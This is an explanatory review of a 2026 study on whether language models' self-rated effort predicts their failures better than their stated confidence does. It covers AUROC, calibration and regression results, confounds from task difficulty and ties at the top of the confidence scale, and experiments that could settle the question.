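For most models, effort ratings predict failure better than confidence ratings do, and ability ratings often do too. The advantage is largest for open-weight models whose confidence ratings carry almost no information. It is smaller for the stronger models, and confidence was the better predictor overall for one of them, GPT-5.2 mini. The evidence comes from a single study that Bhattacharyya and colleagues published in May 2026.

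### The experiment

Twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks in eight domains: coding, mathematics, science, multilingual reasoning, understanding the world, understanding people, known weaknesses of language models, and traditional language tasks. Three were proprietary: GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The other nine were open-weight, ranging from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to DeepSeek V3.2.

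The tasks came in two levels of difficulty. The standard ones were from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and included finding a checkmate in one move, unscrambling words and matching a Swedish proverb to a German one. The hard ones came from newer tests, such as a set of competitive programming problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Each domain had about 400 questions at each level.

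After answering, the model gave seven ratings from 1 to 10: effort, ability, understanding, confidence, pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reversed the effort scale and computed an AUROC for each rating. The main figures pool all the domains at one level, so they mix discrimination between tasks with discrimination within tasks.

### How large is the gain?

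The headline result compares confidence with whichever of the seven ratings worked best for each model, usually effort or ability. On standard tasks, the best rating's AUROC was on average 10.1 points (0.101) higher than confidence's for proprietary models and 8.4 points higher for open ones. On hard tasks, it was 6.7 points higher for proprietary models and 8.9 points higher for open ones.

These figures overstate what a user would gain, because they come from choosing the best rating after the answers were marked. Confidence is one of the seven ratings, so the best rating can never do worse than confidence. Luck probably explains little of the gain, perhaps a point or two with about 3,000 questions at each level. The larger problem is that the best rating differs between models, so a user would need marked answers to find out which one to trust.

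A fairer test uses effort for every model, and the study's appendix contains enough information to do this. It divides the tasks into those with an objectively right answer and those that call for judgement, and averages the AUROC over the two groups. The table shows how much higher effort scored than confidence on that average.

| Model | Effort minus confidence, in AUROC points |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B Instruct | +14.5 |
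| Llama 3.3 70B | +9.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B Instruct | +8.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +6.7 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | +5.8 |
| Phi 4 14B | +5.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | +3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | −3.8 |

Effort predicted failures better than confidence for ten of the twelve models, with an average advantage of about 5 points across all twelve. For GPT, none of the other six ratings predicted failures better than confidence in either group.

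Effort's advantage over confidence shrinks further among similar tasks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also sorted the tasks into 17 narrower, overlapping groups and pooled the answers of all the models. Averaged over those groups, effort had an AUROC of 0.682 and confidence 0.664. Within single domains, effort was most often the best predictor across all models, but for GPT and Claude it was most often confidence. People who use either of those models for one kind of work have little reason to expect effort to do better.

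### What the other ratings add to confidence

A rating can be worth having even if it predicts no better than confidence, provided that it contains different information. To test this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which turns ratings into a probability that the answer is right. They first used confidence alone, then added one other rating and measured how much the fit improved. Their measure was McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$:

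$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\log L_{\text{full}}}{\log L_{\text{null}}}$$

Here $\log L$ is the sum over all questions of the logarithm of the probability that the regression gave to the actual outcome. The full regression uses the ratings, and the null regression predicts the model's average accuracy for every question. A regression that predicts no better than the average scores 0, and one that predicts every outcome correctly with certainty scores 1.

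Adding effort to confidence raised the pseudo-$R^2$ by up to 0.11 on standard tasks and 0.14 on hard ones. These gains are sizeable, because pseudo-$R^2$ is closely related to Cacioli's normalised information, on which token probabilities reached 0.15 to 0.30 for trivia questions. The gains were largest for open models. For proprietary models, they were below 0.05 on standard tasks but larger on hard tasks, where adding ability raised Claude's pseudo-$R^2$ by 0.115.

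Ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance individually added almost no predictive power. In the larger models, none of the three reached an AUROC of 0.65 in any domain. The main exception was the reasoning version of Qwen 3 4B, for which one of these ratings was the best predictor. That model doesn't seem to distinguish the seven questions clearly, so the result is weak evidence about feelings in particular.

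### Combining all seven ratings

Averaging the ratings, the simplest way to combine them, made predictions much worse because the uninformative ratings count as much as the useful ones. Methods that learn from graded answers how to weight the ratings did better. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried two, random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many small decision trees. The table shows the change in AUROC, in points, compared with confidence alone.

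| | Standard, proprietary | Standard, open | Hard, proprietary | Hard, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −12.1 | −6.8 | −11.0 | −10.0 |
| Random forest | +3.3 | +9.2 | +8.2 | +14.7 |
| Gradient boosting | +5.3 | +10.7 | +10.7 | +16.9 |

For proprietary models on standard tasks, the best single rating supposedly gained 10.1 points, but gradient boosting using all seven ratings gained only 5.3. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a learned combination should do roughly as well as its best input. They might be averages over different sets of models, in which case 10.1 would be too high as a figure for all three proprietary models.

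The learned combinations may also predict failures less well on a new task. They were trained on four-fifths of the answers and tested on the rest, and both sets apparently included questions from the same tasks. Ratings of pleasantness or goal relevance could then improve predictions by revealing which task a question came from, since the method has already learned how often the model fails at that task.

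Effort contributed most to both kinds of learned combination, and confidence was never among the top two. This is weaker support for effort than it seems, because importance scores from decision trees tend to favour inputs that take many different values. The models used the whole scale when rating effort but gave mostly high confidence ratings.

### Better ways of asking for confidence

Perhaps confidence did badly because the question was too plain. Prompt design does affect the confidence that models report, as *DirEAG* (2026) notes in a summary of earlier work. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore tried three more elaborate prompts on four of the models:

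- **Chain of thought.** The model reasons about the task before it answers and rates its confidence.
- **Multi-step.** The model divides the task into steps, rates its confidence in each one, and then gives an overall rating.
- **Top-k.** The model gives its four best guesses, with a confidence rating for each.

All three prompts improved on the plain confidence question. For GPT, the multi-step prompt raised confidence's AUROC to 0.88 and the top-k prompt raised it to 0.89, the same as a plain ability rating. For Claude, ability was still the best signal, at 0.89, but only by a small margin. For the two open models, even the improved confidence ratings were well behind effort, which reached 0.89 for Qwen 3 30B and 0.83 for Llama 3.3 70B.

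So a developer using a strong proprietary model can get about the same benefit by asking for confidence more carefully, though the model has less to write when asked for a plain ability rating. Nobody combined the two approaches, for example by asking for an effort rating after a chain of thought, so effort ratings may be able to do better than the plain version did.

The AUROCs in this comparison are high in large part because of the choice of tasks. To save money, the researchers used five standard tasks, and the models' average accuracy ranged from 4% (pronunciation of Japanese characters) to 89% (cause and effect). A signal that identified only a question's task would have an AUROC of about 0.8. The comparison therefore mainly shows which ratings best separate the five tasks, and gives much less evidence about which ones pick out wrong answers within a task.

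### Is effort better calibrated?

An effort rating of 3 out of 10 isn't an estimate of the probability of success, so calibration is an odd property to look for in it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues nevertheless rescaled each rating so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1, reversed the effort scale, and treated the result as a probability of being right.

By this measure, effort was the least optimistic rating on hard tasks. Averaged over the twelve models, it overestimated accuracy by 13 percentage points, compared with 39 for ability and 42 for confidence. The models differed widely, as the results for GPT and Claude show. In the table, a positive gap means the rating was too optimistic.

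| | Effort | Ability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT**, gap on standard tasks | +1.5 | +0.4 | +10.8 |
| **GPT**, gap on hard tasks | +25.7 | +43.3 | +37.2 |
| **Claude**, gap on standard tasks | −16.9 | −8.4 | −2.5 |
| **Claude**, gap on hard tasks | −6.0 | +16.8 | +19.6 |

GPT was far too optimistic about hard tasks on all three ratings, though least so on effort. That advantage seems to be mostly because its effort ratings were more pessimistic than its confidence ratings by a roughly fixed amount. From standard to hard tasks, the gap between rating and accuracy grew by 24 points for effort and 26 for confidence, so neither rating adjusted enough for the fall in accuracy. Claude's effort ratings were close to its accuracy on hard tasks but much too pessimistic on standard ones, where its confidence ratings were nearly right.

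Claude is an exception to the general finding that effort has the lowest calibration error. On standard tasks, the calibration part of its Brier score was 0.041 for effort and 0.007 for confidence. Effort had slightly better resolution (0.032 against 0.026), but not by enough to make up the difference. Claude's confidence ratings were therefore more accurate than its effort ratings when read directly as probabilities.

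The stretching can also produce strange results, such as a calibration error of 0.709 for Gemini's self-esteem ratings on standard tasks. This probably happened because nearly all of those ratings were close to the lowest value Gemini used and so became probabilities near 0. Conversely, some ratings look well calibrated only because they stay near the middle of the scale, which is how Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain the low calibration errors of pleasantness and self-esteem.

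Effort's higher resolution is stronger evidence in its favour, because recalibration cannot improve resolution. On hard tasks, resolution averaged 0.046 for effort, 0.027 for ability and 0.020 for confidence. Claude was again an exception, with higher resolution for ability (0.071) than for effort (0.054). In the instruct version of Qwen 3 30B, resolution was 0.000 for confidence and 0.055 for effort, so nearly all the usable information was in the effort rating.

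Two other papers support the finding that plain confidence ratings are poor, though neither tested effort. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in right and wrong answers. It also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own rather than the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was near 0 when the user gave the answer and as high as 60% when the model did. Asking about effort might avoid some of this bias, because the model doesn't have to endorse its answer.

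### Are the ratings more than noise?

If a model has no settled way of rating its effort, its ratings might change whenever the question changes slightly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this with four models on the five-task subset by replacing the numbers with ten phrases, from "not at all" to "completely / to the fullest extent". They measured agreement between the two scales with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means identical ratings. Agreement was 0.78 to 0.89 for effort, 0.86 to 0.95 for ability and 0.78 to 0.95 for confidence, but lower for self-esteem, at 0.55 to 0.61. Asking for one rating at a time also made little difference.

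The researchers also used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain why ratings rise and fall together. Most of the larger models had two factors. Effort, ability, understanding and confidence depended mainly on one, and pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance on the other. Several smaller models had only one factor for all the ratings. In the three smallest, effort ratings didn't fall as ability and confidence ratings rose, so a high effort rating may not mean the same thing in those models.

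These checks rule out the simplest objection, that the models were picking numbers at random. But stable ratings can still be wrong, and the checks don't show that effort predicts failure equally well under every wording.

### What counted as a failure

The comparison depends on correct marking, and some of the marking was crude. On Humanity's Last Exam, an answer had to match the official one exactly, so a right answer in different notation would count as a failure. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that this may be stricter than the exam's own method. In competitive programming, a program that passed only half the test cases counted as a success, even though it didn't solve the problem. In a task on rewriting scientific headlines, success depended on how much the wording overlapped with a reference headline.

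Some of the recorded failures may not have been real errors. Claude answered only one of 43 questions about moral comparisons correctly (2.3%), whereas guessing between the two possible answers would have given about half. Claude may have systematically disagreed with the answer key, but a problem with the format of its replies seems more likely.

Marking errors like these can favour one signal over another, as Cacioli's withdrawn result shows, though they don't always. Exact matching could make effort ratings seem to predict failures better than they do if models give high effort ratings to questions with complicated answers, because correct answers to those questions are the most likely to differ from the official wording and be marked wrong. Re-marking the hard questions with a more careful method would show whether this affects the comparison.

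Most of the tasks had a definite right answer, so the results may not carry over to essays, advice or long conversations. There was also no human comparison group.

### Have newer models changed the picture?

Effort may have a smaller advantage in the newer models that have replaced the ones in this experiment. On standard tasks, the calibration of confidence and ability improved with model size and approached that of effort. Effort also compared worst with confidence in GPT, one of the strongest models tested. On hard tasks, however, confidence was much less well calibrated than effort even in large models, and GPT's effort ratings had better resolution than its confidence ratings (0.070 against 0.043). The advantage may therefore last longest on tasks that are still difficult for a given model.

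No independent replication seems to have appeared by November 2026. Later studies mostly address other questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions, but it compared ways of measuring confidence and did not include effort or ability ratings.

The closest related work is on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), newer models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 could not reliably choose a suitable setting from a task's description. This does not contradict the earlier result, because choosing a setting requires predicting how much difference extra reasoning would make, whereas an effort rating only has to be higher on the questions the model gets wrong. A model could give useful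 ratings and still choose its settings badly, particularly since more reasoning doesn't always help. When Sun and colleagues raised one version of GPT-5.6 from its high setting to the next one up, it solved five more tasks on a test of terminal work but failed eight that it had solved before.

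## How much of the advantage of effort ratings is self-knowledge?

Self-knowledge probably accounts for little of the advantage. Effort ratings seem to beat confidence ratings mainly because models use more of the scale when rating effort, and because effort ratings better indicate which tasks are hard. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for how hard another model rated each question, effort ratings added no more information than confidence ratings did.

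### Ties at the top of the scale

Across the twelve models, 37.3% of confidence ratings were 10 out of 10, the most optimistic rating. Only 6.0% of effort ratings were 1, the equivalent on that scale. This matters because repeated ratings create ties, which count only half in an AUROC.

Suppose a model can tell perfectly how well it answered eight questions. If it spreads its ratings across the scale, its four right answers get 10, 9, 8 and 7 and its four wrong ones get 6, 5, 4 and 3, for an AUROC of 1. Now suppose it habitually turns every rating of 5 or more into a 10. The right answers all get 10, and the wrong ones get 10, 10, 4 and 3. Of the 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer is rated higher in 8 and ties in the other 8, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the model also turns the 4 into a 10, the AUROC falls to 0.625, even though its judgement is as good as before, because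 more of the differences it can detect are missing from its ratings.

As a rough estimate, if 37.3% of right answers and 37.3% of wrong answers have the top rating, about 14% of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer tie there. If a finer scale would put 70% of those pairs in the correct order, the ties lower AUROC by about 3 points, compared with effort's average lead over confidence of about 5 points. Ties at 8 and 9 would increase the loss, as would any model that gives 10 much more often than the average.

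Bhattacharyya and colleagues also checked whether a rating predicts failure better on tasks where it varies more. The rank correlation between a task's spread of ratings and its AUROC was 0.32 for confidence and 0.33 for ability, but only 0.04 for effort. They conclude that effort stays informative even when it varies little.

Alternatively, effort ratings may already vary enough on nearly every task that more spread doesn't help, which would support the ceiling explanation. The difference between 0.04 and 0.32 could also be chance, since there are only 45 tasks and subtasks.

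There is some separate evidence that AUROC is lower when ratings are crowded together. Among the six models that Dai and Wang tested, those with more varied confidence ratings tended to have a higher AUROC (rank correlation of about 0.66), though six models is a very small sample.

If ties at the top of the confidence scale explain the advantage, asking about effort elicits more of the information that confidence ratings would have conveyed without those ties, and doesn't draw on any extra self-knowledge. This fits the finding that more elaborate confidence prompts made GPT's confidence ratings as informative as its ability ratings.

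### Recognising hard tasks

The main results pool many tasks, so they reward a rating for recognising the task. Let $w$ be the share of pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which both answers come from the same task. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

In this experiment, $w$ is only about 3%, estimated from the number of questions in each standard task and the models' average accuracy on it. The other 97% of pairs compare answers from different tasks. A rating that distinguished wrong answers from right ones within each task would also order more of those pairs correctly, but so would a rating that depended only on the task.

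This imbalance is even stronger for agents. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found that over 99.93% of pairs in their collections of agent runs compared different tasks or different models. In one collection, they scored each run by how often the same model had failed at the same task. These scores had a pooled AUROC of 0.945, even though they cannot separate a good attempt at a task from a bad one.

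Effort ratings carry more information about tasks than confidence ratings do. For each model, Bhattacharyya and colleagues correlated its average rating on each standard task with its accuracy on that task. With the effort scale reversed, the correlation was stronger for effort than for confidence in nine of the twelve models, and it averaged 0.57 for effort and 0.39 for confidence.

Gemini was one of the exceptions. Its average effort ratings tracked task accuracy less well than its average confidence ratings did (0.30 against 0.55), yet effort had a clearly higher AUROC. The ceiling on confidence ratings may explain this better. If nearly all of Gemini's confidence ratings are the same, most pairs of answers tie, but small differences in the averages can still rank the tasks well.

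Models also agree about effort far more than about anything else. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ranked the tasks by each model's average rating and compared the twelve rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.83 for effort and 0.57 for confidence on standard tasks, and 0.81 and 0.58 on hard ones. On the standard tasks, the average rank correlation between two models is about 0.81 for effort and about 0.53 for confidence.

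Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer two interpretations, both about differences between tasks. Effort may track a general level of difficulty, or effort ratings may differ more from task to task, which makes the rankings less noisy. As with shared confidence ratings, agreement between the models doesn't rule out self-knowledge, but it is what we would expect if all twelve were judging the task and not themselves.

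Difficulty ratings that models agree on can still predict a model's own errors poorly. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), more than 20 models rated how difficult exam questions would be for students. Their ratings agreed more with each other than with the students' results, and predicted the models' own mistakes little better than chance. However, the models saw the correct answer while rating, which may have hidden how hard the question would have been for them.

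Effort ratings predict mistakes better than that, but the wide range of tasks raises their AUROC. In domains where a model's accuracy varied more from task to task, its ratings tended to have a higher AUROC. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.54 for ratings of effort, ability, understanding and confidence, so pooling tasks inflates the AUROC of all four.

Effort ratings do less well when the comparison is among similar questions. Within single domains, confidence won most often for GPT and Claude, even though effort led for Claude over broader groups of tasks. Pooling can produce such reversals, and *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) cites this risk in explaining why it does not rely on pooled figures.

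The hard tasks allow a closer look because four of their domains contain only one test each. Across the models, confidence was the best rating more often than any other in competitive programming and advanced mathematics, but not in factual recall or questions about long documents.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also computed AUROC separately for each model on each task, using whichever of the seven ratings worked best in each case. For tasks with an objectively right answer, they estimated this AUROC by regression at about 0.65 to 0.68, depending on the model's accuracy. When they pooled those tasks, effort alone reached 0.75. Even the lower estimates are inflated, because picking the best of seven ratings on a task with 50 or 100 questions can add several hundredths by luck. So the ratings contain some information about individual answers, but there is almost no evidence that effort ratings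 contain more than confidence ratings do.

### Question length and outside judgements of difficulty

A model could also rate its effort from cues that anyone can see, such as the length of the question. On standard tasks, effort ratings correlated at 0.29 with prompt length and 0.14 with response length. On hard tasks, both correlations were 0.13 or less.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether length explains the results by predicting success from prompt and response length, then adding one rating and measuring the improvement in McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$. Effort improved the prediction significantly in all twelve models, and by more than any other rating, so length is not the explanation.

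Question difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the twelve models, rated from 1 to 10 how easy each question would be for a typical language model and, in a separate run, for a typical college graduate. The table shows how much each rating added to the pseudo-$R^2$, averaged over the models, when the regression already included the factors on the left.

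| Already in the regression | Effort | Ability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard tasks**: both lengths | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| Difficulty for language models | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Difficulty for people | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Both difficulty ratings | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| **Hard tasks**: both lengths | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Difficulty for language models | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
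| Difficulty for people | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Both difficulty ratings | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

On standard tasks, effort added 0.088 beyond length but only 0.008 beyond Opus's estimate of difficulty for language models, a fall of about 90%, and its lead over confidence disappeared. An effort rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 50% lower odds of success when the regression included length, but only about 25% lower odds when it included Opus's estimate instead.

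Effort ratings remained significant in only six of the twelve models when the regression included how difficult the tasks were for people, either alone or together with how difficult they were for language models. Confidence ratings were significant in only six models when the regression included just the difficulty for language models. Ability ratings stayed significant in most models under all three controls, the best result by that count. But a single model can change how the ratings compare on this count. By average improvement, ability and confidence were almost equal, and effort was behind both.

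These results show that a capable outside model could supply most of the information in effort ratings. They don't show how the models arrive at their ratings. If a model detected its own difficulty with a question that Opus also rated as hard, the regression would attribute that information to Opus's rating. Opus is also a demanding comparison, because it is more capable than most of the models tested and may sometimes solve the question while judging it.

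The advantage that remains after the controls may not be self-knowledge either. A single rating from one model is a noisy measure of difficulty, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge, so an effort rating could improve the prediction just by being a second noisy measure of difficulty. Opus also saw only the question, while the models gave their ratings after answering. An outside rater who could also read the answers might account for more of the advantage.

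### How stretching the ratings affects calibration

The lower calibration error of effort ratings is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than their higher AUROC, because stretching each model's ratings to run from 0 to 1 makes calibration error depend heavily on where those ratings lie.

Suppose a model occasionally uses the whole scale but rates its effort 6 on almost every question. With the scale reversed, a 6 becomes a probability of 0.44. If the model gets 44% of the hard questions right, its effort ratings will look almost perfectly calibrated on them, despite containing almost no information. If it gets 70% of the standard questions right, the same ratings will look 26 points too pessimistic. A confidence rating of 9 becomes 0.89, which is 45 points too optimistic on the hard questions. Claude's effort ratings followed this pattern and matched its accuracy much better on hard tasks than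 on standard ones.

The stretching also depends on the most extreme ratings. A confidence rating of 8 becomes 0.78 if the model's lowest rating was 1, but 0.33 if its lowest was 7, so one stray rating can change every probability. As with Claude, the calibration part of the Brier score was worse for effort than for confidence in Qwen 3 30B Instruct on standard tasks and in the reasoning version of Qwen 3 4B on hard ones.

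A fairer test would use half of the answers to estimate how often each rating goes with success, then measure calibration on the other half. Confidence would probably lose most of its disadvantage in calibration. This adjustment would leave AUROC almost unchanged, as stretching does, because neither reorders the ratings much. The choice of scale therefore cannot explain why effort separates right answers from wrong ones better in the pooled results.

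### Why do larger models report less effort?

The best evidence that effort ratings reflect the model as well as the task is that larger models reported less effort on the same standard tasks (a correlation of −0.45 with model size). If effort ratings were a fixed judgement of the task, they would not change with model size. Larger models also reported more ability (0.46) and more understanding (0.52), while confidence rose less (0.25). On hard tasks, the correlation with model size weakened to −0.25 for effort and was −0.08 for confidence.

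This suggests that the ratings don't only describe the task, but it is weak evidence about individual answers. The models agree closely on the order of the tasks, so larger models seem mainly to lower their effort ratings by a similar amount on every task. Such a shift can't help a model tell which of its own answers are wrong, though it could help someone compare two models.

A change in ratings with model size is not a reliable sign of self-knowledge. Self-esteem ratings had the strongest correlation with size on standard tasks, at −0.54, yet they barely predict success. Larger models may have learned to talk about themselves differently. The evidence is also weaker than its significance levels suggest. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report P < 0.001 even for the correlation of −0.08, which is impossible with twelve independent observations, so the test must have counted many ratings from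 the same model separately.

A more revealing comparison would use two sizes of one model, such as Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 30B. If effort ratings reflect each model's own ability, the drop in ratings from the smaller model to the larger one should be greatest on questions that only the larger model solves. If the drop is just as large on questions that both models fail, the larger model probably just gives lower effort ratings in general.

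### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could settle this only by comparing answers with the same outside cues. The strictest way is to have a model attempt each question many times and rate every attempt, then compute AUROC only between right and wrong attempts at the same question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that a score based on the question alone must get exactly 0.5 on this test.

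Many signals do much worse when both answers are to the same question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a score based on a model's certainty about its tokens ranked the right answer first in 80.1% of pairs from different questions, but only 58.3% of pairs from the same question, with ties counting half. If effort ratings still beat confidence ratings on same-question pairs, the question's general difficulty could not be the reason.

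The experiment does not need to be large. If a model answers each of 200 questions correctly on five of ten attempts, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' formula for chance variation gives a standard deviation of about 0.014, small enough to usually detect a true AUROC of 0.54. Comparing effort with confidence might need more questions, depending on how closely the two ratings agree.

Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question can't show whether a model recognises questions that it always fails, because there are no right attempts to compare. A second test should therefore pair different questions from the same task, one that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong, matched for length, outside difficulty rating and the number of other models that solve them. Ratings from a near-identical model would then show whether any remaining signal is specific to the model being tested.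 Song and colleagues used this control for judgements of grammar.

Researchers could test the ceiling explanation at the same time, or with the existing data. They would combine the most optimistic effort ratings into a single level until it held as many answers as the top confidence rating does, then recompute both AUROCs. If effort ratings no longer did better, their advantage probably came from being spread more widely across the scale.

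Probes could then help test whether effort ratings draw on the model's internal activity, a question Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave to future work. Researchers would first find activity that separates right from wrong attempts at the same question, then change that activity while keeping the question and answer fixed. If moving the activity towards the pattern typical of failure raises the effort rating, the rating depends on more than the text.

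The probe needs the same controls as the ratings. Bulut trained a probe on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model after the first four tokens of its answers to mathematics problems. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its AUROC between attempts at the same problem was 0.496. Subtracting each problem's average activations before training removed much of the information about difficulty, and the resulting probe reached at most 0.556 over the first 512 tokens. Effort ratings come after the answer, when the activations may contain more information about how the attempt went.

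## How does the signal change with the type of task?

Self-ratings may predict failure better when a model recalls a fact than when it reasons in several steps, but the evidence is mixed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found this difference across their 12 models, while a later study of two newer models mostly found the reverse. Probes trained on trivia did badly on word problems, which is stronger evidence that a signal that works for recall may not work for reasoning.

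### Sorting tasks by what they demand

When Bhattacharyya and colleagues sorted their tasks by subject, they found no pattern in which rating best predicted failure. They then used five schemes to sort the same tasks into task classes, groups of tasks that make the same kind of demand. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled each of 45 tasks and subtasks, and each received the majority label. The last column shows how well the three models agreed (Fleiss' kappa), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

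| Scheme | Classes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking required | Remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate, create | 0.62 |
| Speed of thinking | System 1 (fast, automatic), System 2 (slow, deliberate) | 0.60 |
| Knowledge required | Factual, conceptual, procedural | 0.57 |
| Reasoning required | Causal, deductive, mathematical and others, or none (retrieval) | 0.54 |
| Type of answer | Objective, subjective | 0.54 |

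Effort was the best predictor in more models than any other rating for most classes of task, especially those that need complex reasoning. For factual, System 1 and retrieval tasks, confidence and ability were more often the best. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that how much effort a model makes has no inherent connection with whether it retrieves a fact correctly. The table shows the AUROC for the pooled answers of all 12 models.

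| Task class | Effort | Confidence | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.683 | 0.825 | Ability, 0.856 |
| Procedural knowledge | 0.769 | 0.681 | Effort |
| System 1 | 0.665 | 0.697 | Ability, 0.718 |
| System 2 | 0.722 | 0.638 | Effort |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.624 | 0.592 | Effort |
| Causal reasoning | 0.540 | 0.587 | Understanding, 0.600 |

Pooling probably inflates the figures for factual questions, because these range from easy ones, such as which element has atomic number 1, to obscure ones, such as the year a philosopher introduced a particular phrase.

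Confidence did best on competitive programming and advanced mathematics, although effort usually suits reasoning tasks better. For GPT-5.2 mini, choosing the best rating for each class of task instead of always using confidence raised the average AUROC by less than one point under every scheme.

### How large is the gap between recall and reasoning?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked whether failures are easier to predict on some classes of task. They took the best rating's AUROC for each model on each task and fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that treats each AUROC as the sum of a baseline, separate amounts for the task's class, the model's accuracy on the task and the model itself, and some noise. The amount for the model accounts for some models' ratings being more informative on every task. Claude's AUROCs, for example, were about 0.05 above average.

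For a typical model that is right half the time, the regression predicts an AUROC of about 0.64 on a commonsense reasoning task and 0.77 on a retrieval task. The table gives the estimated differences between task classes, with their standard errors.

| Comparison | Difference in AUROC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval over commonsense reasoning | 0.134 | 0.023 |
| Factual over conceptual knowledge | 0.085 | 0.018 |
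| System 1 over System 2 | 0.040 | 0.011 |
| Objective over subjective answers | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| Procedural over conceptual knowledge | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Mathematical over commonsense reasoning | 0.004 | 0.020 |

Apart from retrieval, no type of reasoning differed significantly from commonsense reasoning, so the main divide is between retrieval and everything else. The gap is smaller for System 1 tasks, probably because they include much besides recall, such as judging whether an excuse is reasonable.

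These estimates avoid the problem of pooling because each AUROC comes from a single task. When each model's answers are pooled within a class, the task-by-task result reverses, and the best rating has a higher AUROC on System 2 tasks (0.736) than on System 1 tasks (0.705).

### Three retrieval tasks

The largest gap depends on only three retrieval tasks: AA-Omniscience (the test of obscure facts) and two about the periodic table. The factual class adds a fourth task, judging whether a sentence contains an anachronism. The regression adjusts for each language model but not for each task, so it treats 12 models' results on three tasks as 36 separate observations. Any quirk of one task is therefore counted 12 times, once for each model, and the standard errors are probably too small.

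The AA-Omniscience prompt told the models that admitting they did not know was better than giving a wrong answer. If a model declined to answer and this was marked as a failure, a low rating afterwards only repeated what the model had already said. That would make failures on this task unusually easy to predict.

The periodic table tasks have a different problem, which is that the larger models probably made too few mistakes on them to measure AUROC precisely. With 100 questions, the AUROC of a rating unrelated to correctness has a standard deviation of about 0.06 if half the answers are wrong, but 0.13 if only five are. Choosing the best of seven ratings would then inflate the AUROC more on the easier task.

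The labels are uncertain too. For eight of the 45 tasks, the three labelling models each chose a different type of reasoning, and the researchers settled the label by hand. One periodic table task, with questions such as which element has one more proton than nitrogen, appears under both retrieval and mathematical reasoning. In the scheme that classifies tasks by the thinking they require, AA-Omniscience counts as "evaluate". This left only one task under "remember", and the researchers dropped that class.

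Question format could also create a gap between retrieval and reasoning tasks. All three retrieval tasks require the model to produce an answer, while many of the reasoning tasks offer options, so a model can be right by luck. Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 two-option questions without guessing, guesses the rest and gets 25 of those right. Even if it gives every guess the same low rating and every other answer a high one, its ratings have an AUROC of only 0.83, because the lucky guesses are rated the same as the wrong ones. Without options, nearly every guess would be wrong and the AUROC would be close to 1.

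Format is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because most of the mathematical reasoning tasks also require the model to produce an answer or write a program, and failures on them were no easier to predict than failures on commonsense questions. The gap is therefore plausible, but three retrieval tasks are too few to establish it for recall in general.

### A study that mostly found the reverse

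*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions, 500 problems from a mathematics question site and 400 logic puzzles. Each model first estimated its chance of success without trying to solve the problem. It then answered in a separate step and rated the result.

| | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4**, trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.194 |
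| **GPT-5.4**, mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.315 |
| **GPT-5.4**, logic | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.286 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6**, trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.077 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6**, mathematics | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.108 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6**, logic | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.472 |

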